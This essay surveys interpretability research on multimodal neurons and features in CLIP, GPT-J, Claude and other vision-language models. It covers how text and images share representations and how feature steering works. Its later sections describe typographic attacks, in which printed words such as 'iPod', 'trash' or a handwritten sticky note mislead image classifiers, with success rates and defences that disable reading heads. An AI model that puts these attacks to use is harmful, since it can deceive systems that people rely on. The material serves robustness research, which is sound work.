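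Other parallels are looser. The group found no neuron for Jennifer Aniston, but did find one for the television series *Friends* that fires for her. Most people CLIP can recognise have no neuron of their own, and the network represents them by combining neurons for related things. The lack of a dedicated neuron is therefore weak evidence that a network can't recognise someone.

### One person as the tallest peak

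Donald Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. They labelled about 650 images that activated one such neuron to different degrees. Activations have no natural scale, so the researchers measured them in standard deviations from zero. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. Such extreme values are less rare than in a normal distribution because the activations have much thicker tails. "Related" covers more than images of Trump himself, since the neuron also responds to effigies, caricatures, "Make America Great Again" hats and slogans about the border wall.

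It fires more weakly for people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Its activation falls below zero for some images, including pictures of the musicians Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game *Fortnite*, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. The group had only four labelled images relating to black and gay rights, so they checked this result by searching for ten new images on each subject, which reliably produced activations of roughly −3 to −6.

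In another experiment, the researchers searched the web for pictures of 11 people, each "giving a speech at a microphone", and compared the Trump neuron's median response to each person. The common setting made it less likely that a podium or a crowd explained the differences. The experiment also measured responses to specific people, which was not possible with the labelled images. The strength of the response matched the researchers' informal sense of how closely each person was associated with Trump. They proposed thinking of a person neuron as a landscape of associations in which the person is the tallest peak.

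How selective the CLIP neuron appears depends on the cut-off. At 30 standard deviations, it is selective for Trump and things that stand for him, while at a much lower cut-off it responds to a political circle. The recordings give no reason to prefer either cut-off. Concept cells raise a similar problem, but any one of them seldom responds to a given associate, whereas the CLIP neuron regularly responds to associates, though more weakly.

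A second case shows that a label based on the images that activate a neuron most strongly can miss what it usually responds to. CLIP has neurons for geographic regions that respond to country names, buildings, clothing, wildlife and the right part of an unlabelled world map. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images for one that responds to East Africa. The neuron responded most strongly to flags, country names and similar national symbols. At medium strength, which occurs far more often, it responded mostly to people of African descent. The researchers suggest that a flag is stronger evidence of a region than a person's appearance, but is seen less often. "East Africa" describes the strongest responses fairly well, but it would mislead anyone who used the neuron's ordinary activity to decide where a photograph was taken.

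These associations are the main reason the group preferred "topic feature" to "concept neuron". They applied the same caution to emotion neurons, one of which responds both to smiles and to words such as "joy". They note that such neurons respond to cues associated with an emotion, and that an image containing a word for an emotion need not show anyone who feels it. This is close to the authority view's complaint, since the word "joy" on a greetings card indicates the card's subject without establishing anyone's mood.

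### Neurons joined by spelling

CLIP also has neurons that respond to subjects connected by little more than shared letters. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another responds to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call these neurons *conjoined*. Their subjects overlap superficially in one kind of image, such as images of text, but the neuron also responds to other renderings of each subject.

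Such a neuron would pass a loose test. Suppose a researcher showed the first neuron a photograph of Philadelphia, a drawing of the city and its printed name, with spiders and apples as the other stimuli. If it responded to all three images of the city and nothing else, it would count as a unit for Philadelphia. With pictures of Manila and the word "Philippines", it could also pass as a unit for the Philippines. Only a test that included both places would reveal the problem, and a researcher would have little reason to include both without already suspecting that the shared spelling mattered.

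Such mistaken links can extend beyond text. The group found a neuron for angels that also responds to the words "Los Angeles" and to California on a map. The outline of California doesn't look like an angel, so the link presumably comes from the city's name.

The researchers had not ruled out that conjoined neurons are a coincidence, because one neuron can respond to so many kinds of image that some would share a word fragment by chance. If the phenomenon is real, it may be left over from early training, when the network could not yet tell similar words apart. It may also arise because the words are still hard to distinguish in some conditions, such as very large type, or because packing several subjects into one neuron is efficient.

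Conjoined neurons are consistent with the sufficiency view, which requires selectivity, because a neuron that responds to two unrelated places isn't selective for either. But they make it harder to establish that a unit is selective. In recordings from people, the obvious stimuli to add when testing for selectivity are associates of the person the neuron responds to. Tests of a network that learned to read from captions also have to include things whose names look alike.

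### A text model that receives images

Every CLIP neuron described so far belongs to a network trained on images and captions together. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) looked for similar units in a system whose language and vision networks were trained separately. The system joins GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, to BEIT, an image encoder trained without any text. The only connection between them is a single linear layer, trained on captioned images while both networks stayed fixed. This layer turns each of an image's 196 patches into a list of 4,096 numbers, which GPT-J receives in place of words. GPT-J then continues the phrase "A picture of".

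The researchers compare the arrangement to a question William Molyneux asked the philosopher John Locke in 1688: would someone born blind who gained sight recognise by sight the objects they knew by touch? A 2011 study of newly sighted people found that they could not do so immediately but learned within days.

In the artificial version, the linear layer might do all the translating, so that GPT-J receives the equivalent of the word "horse". To check, Schwettmann and colleagues found the five words in GPT-J's vocabulary nearest to each translated image patch. On a standard measure of how well words fit an image, these words scored 19.17, no better than the words nearest to random lists of numbers, which scored 19.22. Actual captions scored 23.62. The translation into recognisable words therefore apparently happens inside GPT-J.

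To find the units involved, they gave each neuron a score for its contribution to a word *c* in the caption:

*g* = *Z* × ∂*y*ₖ/∂*Z*, with *k* = *c*

*Z* is the neuron's activation, *y* is GPT-J's score for the word, and the derivative measures how much a slight increase in activation would raise that score. A neuron therefore ranks high if it is active and has a strong effect on the score. The researchers also worked out which words each neuron makes more likely when active. One neuron in the fourteenth layer is active on the parts of images that show horses, and it makes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden" more likely.

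Two tests measured how selective the high-scoring neurons were. Across 12 object categories, the image regions that activated these neurons matched the object's outline better than those for random neurons in the same layers. In the second test, which used ten categories, neurons were more active on images from their own category than on images from other categories. Results for individual images were less clear-cut. For one photograph, some of the 20 top-scoring neurons favoured words for birds, whales and insects, while others favoured words for aircraft, boats and islands.

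The causal evidence is strong for the group of neurons but limited for any single one, because thousands were switched off at once. Switching off up to 6,400 random neurons hardly changed the probability of the chosen caption word, whereas switching off the same number of top-scoring neurons lowered it by 80% on average. Those 6,400 are only about 1.4% of the neurons of this type in GPT-J.

"Multimodal" also means different things for the Spider-Man neuron and the horse neuron. The Spider-Man neuron responds to a picture of a spider and to a picture of the word "spider", while the horse neuron responds to a picture of a horse and promotes words about horses in the output. This is evidence that the horse neuron connects images with language, but a full test of cross-rendering invariance would also measure its response when GPT-J receives the word "horse" as text.

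### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Claude 3 Sonnet accepts both text and images, and Templeton and colleagues measured how the same feature responds to each. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to the bridge itself and, more weakly, to similar bridges, monuments and other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers trained their sparse autoencoder on text alone, so the match between text and pictures could not have come from selecting features that worked for images. However, the evidence for images consists of examples, with no count of how many pictures of the bridge the feature misses.

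A good description of a feature requires specificity and sensitivity, which correspond roughly to selectivity and invariance. A feature is specific if its subject is reliably present whenever the feature is active, and sensitive if the feature is reliably active whenever its subject is present. When another Claude model graded about 1,000 activations, strong activations nearly always fitted the description and weak ones fitted it less well. Sensitivity was harder to measure because it requires an unbiased set of texts about the subject.

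As a basic check, Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and removed any English in parentheses. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek. CLIP's neurons respond to words in fewer scripts. Goh and colleagues found some that responded to words in French, German, Spanish and Indonesian, but found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning.

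Templeton and colleagues then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum while the model answered questions. According to Anthropic, Claude usually said it had no physical form when asked about it, but now replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". The experiment shows that the feature influences what the model writes, specifically by making it write about the bridge. However, this setting is far outside the feature's normal range, and the answer is not evidence that the model can tell when the bridge is relevant.

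Whether a concept has its own unit also depends partly on the researchers' settings. Their smallest autoencoder had one feature for San Francisco, while the middle one had two more specific features and the largest had eleven. Even the largest had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list all the boroughs.

Two features for computer code give more direct evidence about which cue determines a feature's response. One responds to the misspelling "rihgt" in three programming languages, where the typo causes an error, but not in an English sentence. It also responds to errors that look nothing like a typo, such as division by zero. The other feature responds to functions that add numbers. It is active on a function called "bar" when the code defines "bar" as addition, but not when the code defines it as multiplication. It also responds when "bar" doesn't add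 numbers itself but calls another function that does.

The function's definition determines whether the second feature responds, as it should. When the researchers activated the feature during a multiplication problem, the model gave the result of 1 × 2 as 3 and explained that the function returned a sum. The feature therefore affects how the model interprets code as well as responding to it. But "foo" and "bar" are placeholder names that give no hint of what a function does, so a cue conflict between name and definition would require a function called "add" that multiplies.

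### An eye in prose, keyboard art and drawing code

The eye feature described earlier responds to a wider range of renderings than most of these units, although all the renderings reach the model as text. The drawing code was SVG, which describes a picture through shapes, coordinates and colours. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) removed all comments from this code, so nothing in it named the face or its parts. They found similar features in models ranging from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's team asks readers to treat the work as they would a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting.

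The eye feature can activate with very little context. In a face made of keyboard characters, two "@" signs activate it when accompanied by one underscore and the slashes of a forehead. In SVG, one large circle for the head is enough context. The feature stops activating if the researchers move the eyes above the rest of the face, even when the whole face comes after them.

This happens because the model processes text in order. When it reaches a circle at the top of the file, it has no information about the shapes that come later. In a dog that a person had drawn in SVG, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, and no nose feature responded. When the nose was moved below the eyes in the code, a nose feature responded. Since a dog's nose and eyes don't overlap, both versions should produce the same picture. The response therefore differs between two descriptions of the same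 drawing, and a test with finished images could not detect this failure of invariance.

In a drawing of a dog that Claude had generated, the mouth feature responded most strongly to one of the curves that form the mouth. When Tarng and colleagues moved the mouth and tail away from the eyes in the code, the feature instead responded most strongly to the dog's red collar, and stayed active through the code for the bell. The collar was a rounded red rectangle, which would make a plausible mouth in another cartoon. Its new position closer to the eyes in the code may also have contributed. The researchers raise both explanations but don't choose between them.

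They compare this to pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in clouds or breakfast cereal. People who see a face in a cloud usually know that it is a cloud, but the activation of one feature cannot show whether the model had anything equivalent to that knowledge. On the authority view, the coordinates should matter more than colour because they place the collar in relation to the head. A useful follow-up would vary position and colour separately and ask the model what the shape was.

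In a separate experiment, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model the code for a smiling yellow face and asked for a similar drawing. They looked for features that responded to ordinary sentences about things such as smiles and cats, and changed the strength of those features while the model wrote the new code. Setting a "say smile" feature to a strongly negative value produced a frown, and an intermediate value produced a straight mouth. Changing the same feature turned a smile into a frown in keyboard art. A "say cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and a "say wrinkles" feature added wrinkles.

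Some features that the researchers found through prose can control drawings, but most of these were what they call motor features, which make the model more likely to produce a particular word or thing. Perceptual features, which respond to the thing in the input, worked less well for steering. The successful steering therefore supports labels such as "say smile" more than the label on the eye feature.

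### How common are these units?

The best-known examples are units that researchers picked out because they were striking. Surveys of whole sets of features give a different impression, at least at first. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on the final outputs of CLIP and three other vision-language models. They gave each feature a modality score:

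score = average activation on images / (average activation on images + average activation on text)

A feature that responds only to images scores 1, one that responds only to text scores 0, and one that responds equally to both scores 0.5. In all four models, features scoring near 0 or 1 accounted for almost all of the activation.

This need not contradict the discovery of multimodal neurons in CLIP, because the two studies mean different things by text. Goh and colleagues gave the image encoder pictures of words, while Papadimitriou and colleagues gave the text encoder captions. A feature that responded to photographs of spiders and to pictures of the word "spider", but never to a caption, would count as multimodal in the first study and as a pure image feature in the second. The main examples in the two studies differ in the same way.

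| Unit | How pictures reach the network | How the unit connects to words |
|---|---|---|
| Spider-Man neuron (Goh and colleagues) | As pixels | Responds to pictures of words |
| Horse neuron (Schwettmann and colleagues) | Through a separate image encoder | Makes related words more likely in the output |
| Golden Gate Bridge feature (Templeton and colleagues) | As image input | Responds to text |
| Eye feature (Tarng and colleagues) | As text that forms or describes a drawing | Responds to text |

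The method of finding features matters too. Papadimitriou and colleagues trace part of their result to the autoencoder, which keeps only the strongest features for each input. If images produce slightly higher values than captions for some feature, the autoencoder may keep it for images and almost never for captions, even if the feature's direction has little to do with the difference between them. *Sparse CLIP*, which needed no autoencoder, supports the suspicion that the method contributes. Using the same score, it found that most features responded to both images and captions, even after only 1% of the training.

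Those features could still change a great deal in what they responded to. One responded first to goatee beards, then to the actor Ryan Gosling and finally to the footballer David Beckham. Another, which first responded to red fruits and assorted creatures, became a feature for the dog rose but kept responding to rose hips, the plant's fruit. A "British" feature responds to images of currency, buildings and food, and to words that are mostly city names. These features carry over from pictures to words more evenly than those of Papadimitriou and colleagues, but they are still as associative as Goh's neurons.

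Features that respond to both images and words are often less consistent for images. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, studied features that image patches and words share in the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In one layer, a score for how consistently features respond to a single kind of thing was 0.869 for text and 0.492 for images. A feature for a park bench, for example, might also respond to the grass around it. The researchers grouped neighbouring patches into regions and trained the autoencoder to use the same features throughout a region. In another layer, this raised the share of features with matching descriptions for images and text by 4.3%.

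The number of features counted as multimodal depends on how closely their image and text descriptions must match. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* examined the first 5,000 features of an autoencoder for the model LLaVA-NeXT-8B. A larger model described what each feature's top images had in common and, separately, what its top texts had in common. Only 249 features received both descriptions. The paper classed a feature as multimodal if two other models rated the similarity of its descriptions above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. This gave 132 multimodal features, compared with 2,291 text features and 470 image features. The count would have been 223 with a threshold of 0.7 and 23 with a threshold of 0.9.

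## Do the picture and the written word share one representation in these networks?

A unit that responds to both a photograph of a spider and the written word "spider" may just be adding inputs from two separate pathways, one that processes shapes and textures and one that recognises text. Suppose one number measures how spider-like the picture is, and another measures how closely any text matches "spider". The photograph produces the pattern (8, 0) and the word produces (0, 8). A unit that adds the two numbers responds with 8 both times, so it passes the test for cross-rendering invariance. But the cosine similarity between the two patterns is 0, as it might be for two unrelated things.

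A defender of the sufficiency view can answer that every invariant unit must combine separate pathways to some extent, because a hairy leg and a printed letter have almost nothing in common as pixels. It is still unclear how much the photograph and the word have in common after those pathways meet. If they produce nearly the same pattern across many units, later stages of the network will respond to both in the same way, but if they share only a few units, later stages can still respond to them differently. One unit's responses can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to compare whole patterns, or disable one pathway and check which responses remain.

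### Matching photographs to pictures of words

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, compared photographs with written words using only CLIP's image encoder. They made an image of each category name written on a white background, then assigned each photograph to the category whose word image had the most similar representation.

| Method | Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet (mostly objects) |
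|---|---|---|
| Photograph matched to caption | 37.25% | 56.72% |
| Photograph matched to picture of the word | 15.58% | 10.58% |
| Chance | 0.27% | 0.1% |

(The paper prints the two chance figures in the opposite order, but Places365 has 365 categories and ImageNet has 1,000.) A photograph of a playground is much more likely than chance to be closest to the word "playground". But the link is weak, because on ImageNet the nearest word is wrong nine times out of ten, even though the same model picks the right caption more than half the time.

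CLIP's training helps to explain how the link can be so weak. Pulling two images towards similar captions constrains their similarity to each other only loosely. If two images have cosine similarities *a* and *b* with the same caption, their similarity to each other can be as low as

*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

With *a* and *b* both at 0.3, the minimum is −0.82. Both images could match the caption well by CLIP's standards and still have embeddings that point in very different directions.

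CLIP can also recognize written strings that have no meaning. Materzyńska and colleagues made images of random letter strings and tested whether CLIP could find the matching text among 20,000 candidates. It succeeded for 62% of the nonsense strings, compared with 76% of real words. CLIP had almost certainly never seen those strings, so it must register letters to some extent independently of meaning, and a unit could respond to the word "spider" because of its letters alone.

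### Words printed over pictures

*Language-Biased Image Classification* (Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues, 2022) applies a test from psychology to CLIP. People take longer to categorise a picture when a conflicting word is printed over it, and the delay is greater if the word is close in meaning to the picture. Most psychological accounts assume that the word and the picture activate shared representations of meaning, which then interfere with each other. If closeness in meaning had a similar effect on CLIP, that would suggest that CLIP has shared representations too.

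The researchers used 274 pictures and 150 words, 12 for broad categories such as "animal" and 138 for specific ones such as "dog". They printed every word on every picture, producing 41,100 images. CLIP classified each image using either the broad labels or the specific ones. A label "switched" if it differed from the one CLIP gave the same picture without a word.

| Printed word | CLIP chooses a broad label | CLIP chooses a specific label |
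|---|---|---|
| Broad, such as "animal" | 92.77% switched | 41.24% switched |
| Specific, such as "dog" | 28.29% switched | 73.97% switched |

The two high rates come from conditions in which the printed word was one of the available labels, and nearly all of those switches went to that word. To test whether meaning mattered, Lemesle and colleagues measured how close the printed word was to the picture's original label, using a language model that places words with similar uses near each other. In all four conditions, the closeness scores were about the same whether or not the label switched. Similarity in spelling made no difference either, and the result for meaning held across six versions of the image encoder.

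Lemesle and colleagues also used *representational similarity analysis*, a method from neuroscience that compares patterns of activity. They computed the cosine dissimilarity between the encoder's outputs for every pair among 156 of the pictures. Pictures from the same broad category formed clusters. Printing "animal" on every picture made all the outputs more alike but left the clusters in place, and printing "person" had much the same effect. They argue that if the written word had the same representation as the pictured thing, it should have affected some categories of picture more than others.

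This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. If a printed word adds the same vector **w** to the output for every picture, the difference between any two pictures doesn't change:

(**x** + **w**) − (**y** + **w**) = **x** − **y**

The clusters would largely remain even if **w** pointed exactly towards pictures of animals. Another test in the study avoids this problem by comparing pictures with a printed word to pictures without one. If words and pictures shared a code, printing "animal" on a picture of a chair should make it more similar to pictures of animals in particular. The researchers found no such selective effect. They conclude that CLIP's image encoder represents written words differently from pictures, even though the word dominates when both are present.

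Some of their own results count against a complete separation. When the printed word was not among the available labels, many switches went to a related one, such as "animal" for the word "dog". This happened in 36.30% of switches to a broad label and 45.70% of switches to a specific label. If CLIP had switched at random among the 11 other broad labels, at most about 9% would have matched. Lettering of any kind evidently disturbs CLIP's classification, but meaning adds to the effect. In a separate test, "animal" switched 57.66% of labels, the invented words "atipol" and "alipil" switched 27% and 28%, and a random string of consonants switched 18%.

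Lemesle and colleagues explain the related switches without a shared code in the image encoder. The caption "animal" could lie close to the written word "dog" even if pictured dogs lie somewhere else, which the loose geometry described above allows. This does not explain Materzyńska and colleagues' matching result, because that test used no captions. The two studies are compatible if the image encoder links pictures and words only weakly. A link that yields the right word among 1,000 one time in ten might be too weak to show up in a grid of similarities.

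Lemesle and colleagues also tried captions that all mentioned the printed word and differed only in the object they named. If "dog" was printed on the image, for example, every candidate caption mentioned the word "dog". With these captions, switching for specific words and specific labels fell from 73.97% to 34.92%. The printed word no longer favoured any caption, so the picture had more influence on the choice. The encoder's output must therefore still contain information about the picture alongside the word.

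### Removing the ability to read

If the output keeps the two kinds of information apart, researchers should be able to remove one and keep the other. Materzyńska and colleagues did this with *orthogonal projections*. Their version of CLIP outputs a list of 512 numbers. A projection reduces it to *k* numbers, each measuring how far the output extends in one chosen direction. They trained a "learn to spell" projection to match pictures of text with the text itself while discarding what links photographs to category names, and a "forget to spell" projection to do the reverse.

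A penalty during training kept the *k* directions within each projection close to equal in length and orthogonal (at right angles to one another). This largely restricted the projection to selecting from what the output already contained, without stretching or distorting it. Without the penalty, the "forget to spell" projection recognised only 12.89% of ImageNet photographs. The researchers trained the two projections separately, and the penalty did not require the reading directions to be orthogonal to the object directions.

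| Task | Full output (512 numbers) | Learn to spell (64) | Forget to spell (256) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object in an ImageNet photograph | 56.72% | 0.19% | 50.37% |
| Match a picture of a real word to its text | 76.27% | 91.89% | 1.39% |
| Match a picture of a nonsense string to its text | 61.88% | 88.15% | 0.09% |

Reading worked best with 64 directions, an eighth of the total, and got worse with more or fewer. The reading projection also worked on photographs of real signs and print, where it identified 64.56% of words from lists of 1,000, compared with 69.43% for the full output. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 0.19%, barely above chance, so it retained almost nothing about objects.

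Removing CLIP's ability to read lowered its object recognition accuracy by about six percentage points. Some directions may serve both reading and object recognition, which would be evidence that the two partly share a representation. But 256 numbers might also be too few to hold everything CLIP encodes about objects, and some ImageNet photographs show text on packaging or signs that helps identify the object. A projection of the same size, trained only to preserve object recognition, would help separate these explanations.

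The remaining accuracy on real words, 1.39%, is still far above chance with more than 20,000 candidates, and is about 15 times the figure for nonsense strings. Unlike nonsense strings, real words have a meaning that might survive the loss of their spelling, so the remaining accuracy could come from the part of a word's representation that overlaps with pictures. But real words were also easier for CLIP to begin with. Repeating the test that matched photographs to pictures of words, once within each projection, would show more directly whether the representations overlap.

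### The parts of the network that read

Projections operate on the encoder's final output, so they can't show how the information got there. Many versions of CLIP use a *transformer* as the image encoder. It divides an image into patches and keeps a list of activations for each one, plus an extra list that serves as a summary of the whole image. Small components called *attention heads* copy information from the patches into the summary. Leaving out the other components of a layer, the update is

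new summary = old summary + contribution of head 1 + contribution of head 2 + …

A unit that takes its input from the summary therefore receives a sum, much like the unit in the spider example. One head could supply the picture's contribution and another the word's.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for attention heads that add information about a printed word to the summary. They printed a wrong category name at a random place on each image. At every layer, they trained one simple classifier to identify the object from the summary and another to identify the printed word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually across the layers. Accuracy for the word stayed low at first, jumped in the second half of the network and ended above 99% in every model they tested.

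The researchers then measured what share of each head's attention to the patches went to those with lettering. Most heads showed no preference, but a few strongly favoured the lettering. Starting with these, they switched heads off one at a time, keeping a head off only if the model then got better at naming the object despite the printed word. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by one percentage point. The final set contained 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and 26 of 576 in the largest. Across five models, the sets made up 4.5% to 10.1% of the heads.

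Switching off these heads changed accuracy on ordinary images of 100 categories by less than one percentage point, with a slight rise in the smallest model. On a test of reading words in photographs, accuracy fell by about 8 to 30 points. In the smallest model, it dropped from roughly 56% to 25% on the easier version of the test. Object recognition therefore depends little on these heads, but they don't account for all of CLIP's reading.

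Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, found reading heads by a different route. They picked random directions in the space of a head's output and calculated how much each patch contributed to the output in that direction:

contribution of patch *j* = *A*ⱼ × (*V*ⱼ − *F*)

Here *A*ⱼ is the share of attention that the patch receives, *V*ⱼ is how strongly its content points in the chosen direction, and *F* is the attention-weighted average of *V* over all patches. If the patches with lettering contribute much more than the others across many random directions, the head probably specialises in text. The search needed only 1,280 images without category labels and took less than a minute.

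Disabling these heads made CLIP choose the printed word less often, but it still did so 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the model and the images. Liu and colleagues searched only the last fifth of the layers. In the smallest model, the head that Hufe and colleagues found most attentive to lettering is in layer 6 of 12, outside that range. Since disabling either set of heads weakens the influence of printed words, reading probably doesn't depend on a single set.

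Liu and colleagues also disabled reading heads in the image encoders of newer vision-language models, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3. This improved average accuracy on questions about images with distracting text by less than two points, possibly because these models pass information about every patch to a language model instead of relying on a single summary. Hufe and colleagues warn that words can reach later stages this way even after their method protects the summary.

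Pictures and words can arrive by separate pathways and still merge later. Faces and printed names, for example, presumably reach concept cells through different earlier stages. In CLIP, however, the projections suggest that the two remain largely separable in the image encoder's final output. This separation has some importance on the authority view, because a system can rank an object above its label only if it keeps the two apart. The apparent separation in CLIP makes it less likely that the model mistakes labels for objects merely because it has merged them.

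### Pictures and captions

In these experiments, CLIP received all the written words as part of an image. Papadimitriou and colleagues found mostly features specific to either captions or pictures, which might suggest that the two share very little.

The directions of those features suggest more overlap. The researchers tested how well each direction could distinguish images from captions in general, with 50% accuracy meaning that it was unrelated to the difference. Many features scored close to 50%, especially in CLIP, even though they hardly ever responded to both kinds of input. To find connections between features, the researchers also calculated a *bridge score* for every pair:

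bridge score = average of (*f*ᵢ on an image × *f*ⱼ on its caption) × cos(**d**ᵢ, **d**ⱼ)

As before, *f* is a feature's strength and **d** its direction. The score is high if two features tend to be active on matching images and captions and point in similar directions. An image feature for surfboards, for example, has high scores with a cluster of caption features for related descriptions, so pictures and captions can in this sense share meaning without sharing any features.

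Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, trained one autoencoder on images and another on captions. For each of 65 object categories, they found the image feature that best picked out images of the object and the caption feature that best picked out captions mentioning it. The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged 0.489, an angle of about 61°. Two unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually close to 90° apart. Separately trained autoencoders never learn exactly the same directions, but the image and caption directions differed more than those from two autoencoders trained on the same kind of input.

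This gap helps explain why a single autoencoder tends to split one subject into two features, each with its own direction. If it has to use one feature for both, the best direction lies halfway between the two, and the autoencoder loses a share (1 − ρ)/2 of the feature's squared strength, where ρ is the cosine similarity between the two directions. At 0.489 that is about a quarter. With enough features available, using two is more accurate. The number of "shared" features therefore depends partly on how much error the method allows in order to share a feature.

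The directions still correspond closely enough for researchers to translate between them. Lee and colleagues paired image features one-to-one with caption features, favoring pairs that were most often active on matching images and captions. With these pairs, they ranked the correct caption first for 16.0% of images, compared with 6.1% for a single autoencoder trained on both images and captions, and almost none before the pairing.

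The number of shared features found also depends on the type of autoencoder. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduces one that chooses features one at a time, subtracting what each feature explains before choosing the next. Applied to CLIP, it found many more features that respond to both images and captions than standard autoencoders did. The paper suggests that the first few features account for whatever is specific to images or to captions, so what remains is more likely to be common to both. A low count from a standard autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that the network has no common representation.

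"Shared" can also refer to similarities between different networks. In *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts*, Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025) compared features across models trained on images, on text or on both. They used one measure to identify features of a model such as CLIP that have better counterparts in other vision-language models than in models trained on images alone. They report that these visual features also have counterparts in text encoders, which they see as a sign that training with text influenced them. Such counterparts show that two networks have learned to pick out something similar, but not that either network uses one code for pictures and words.

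Models that answer questions about images have more opportunity to develop a shared representation, because image and text inputs pass through the same layers of a language model. In exploratory tests on one such model, LLaVA 1.5, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the most active features for images of a category with those for text about it, and found some overlap for most categories examined. *Line of Sight* (2025) studied the related model LLaVA-NeXT. Human raters judged a larger share of features to be multimodal in later layers than in earlier ones, which suggests that the model combines images and text gradually. However, the raters checked whether descriptions of what a feature responds to matched for images and text, and a feature that merely added two separate inputs would pass too.

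## What happens when the picture and the written word disagree?

A unit can pass the test for cross-rendering invariance without having any way to handle disagreement. Imagine two units for iPods. Each receives a signal *p*, which is 1 when the image shows an iPod, and a signal *w*, which is 1 when the image contains the word "iPod". The first unit adds the signals and gives more weight to the word:

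activation = 1.0*p* + 1.5*w*

The second unit heeds the word only when nothing in the picture contradicts it. If *c* is 1 when there is a contradiction and 0 otherwise, then

activation = 1.0*p* + 1.5*w*(1 − *c*)

| Image | Adding unit | Checking unit |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of an iPod | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The word "iPod" on a white background | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Photograph of an apple | 0 | 0 |
| The word "apple" on a white background | 0 | 0 |
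| Apple with a label reading "iPod" | 1.5 | 0 |

The two units respond identically to the first four images, which make up the usual test. Their responses show the weights but not how a unit combines them. The units respond differently only to the labelled apple, which is a cue conflict. Suppose each network also has an apple unit of the same kind, which responds to the labelled apple with 1.0. The network of adding units then favours "iPod" by 1.5 to 1.0, while the network of checking units favours "apple" by 1.0 to 0.

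CLIP's output stage turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. With the scaling described earlier, a similarity of 0.30 with the caption "iPod" and 0.25 with "apple" gives "iPod" a probability of 99.3%, and even a lead of 0.01 gives it 73%. So when CLIP assigns a 99% probability to "iPod" for a picture of an apple, the image encoder's output may still be almost as similar to "apple".

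### Typographic attacks on CLIP

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, found that it was using writing in images to classify them and suggested trying to mislead it. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, he and his colleagues put false labels on common objects, most famously an apple labelled "iPod", and often changed CLIP's classification. OpenAI called this a *typographic attack* and noted that it requires only pen and paper.

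To measure how often such attacks work, Goh and colleagues digitally pasted text onto 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They used the same eight positions each time, and the text changed about 7% to 8% of the pixels. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the top answer to the target category. The rates below are for a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to CLIP's activations.

| Text added | Target category | Success rate |
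|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

Most words would probably be less effective than these, because the researchers looked for ones that worked well. They found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by inspecting neurons that were sensitive to text, and "shark" by searching through short category names.

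Only "shark" is part of the name of its category. The other three are merely associated with theirs, so someone who wrote "meow" on a photograph of a dog would not be claiming that the dog was a Siamese cat. CLIP has a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and by activating it the researchers could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. OpenAI discussed these results under the heading "Fallacies of abstraction". It attributed them to CLIP's multimodal neurons generalising across the literal and the iconic, which lets an attacker control the neurons with writing.

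According to Goh and colleagues, the attacks work only on models with multimodal neurons. The response that many researchers take as a sign of an abstract concept therefore also makes this mistake possible. It does not make the mistake inevitable, since the checking unit responds just as strongly to the written word when it appears alone.

### Sticky notes beside real objects

Text pasted eight times across a photograph doesn't look much like a real label. For a more realistic test, *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,162 photographs, each showing an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". Nine people took the photographs, which cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words. The researchers also made a copy of each photograph with the writing covered in the colour of the note, so any difference in accuracy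 between the two versions should come from the writing.

Researchers tested 99 models of CLIP's general type by comparing each image with two captions, one for the object and one for the written word. Adding the written word to the photograph lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average. One of OpenAI's original CLIP models fell from 99.2% to 33.9%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the written words were steering that model towards the wrong answer. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones, but models with the same architecture and training method scored between 68% and 92% on the labelled photographs, depending on their training data.

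Westerhoff and colleagues also tested models that join an image encoder to a language model and can answer questions. They asked "What entity is depicted in the image?" and offered the same two options. The LLaVA models in this group all use the OpenAI encoder that scored 33.9%. With a language model of 13 billion parameters, LLaVA scored 58.0% on the labelled photographs, and with one of 34 billion it scored 84.9%. The encoder must therefore preserve enough information about the object for a better language model to choose correctly most of the time. (Unlike CLIP, LLaVA doesn't have to rely on a single summary of the image.)

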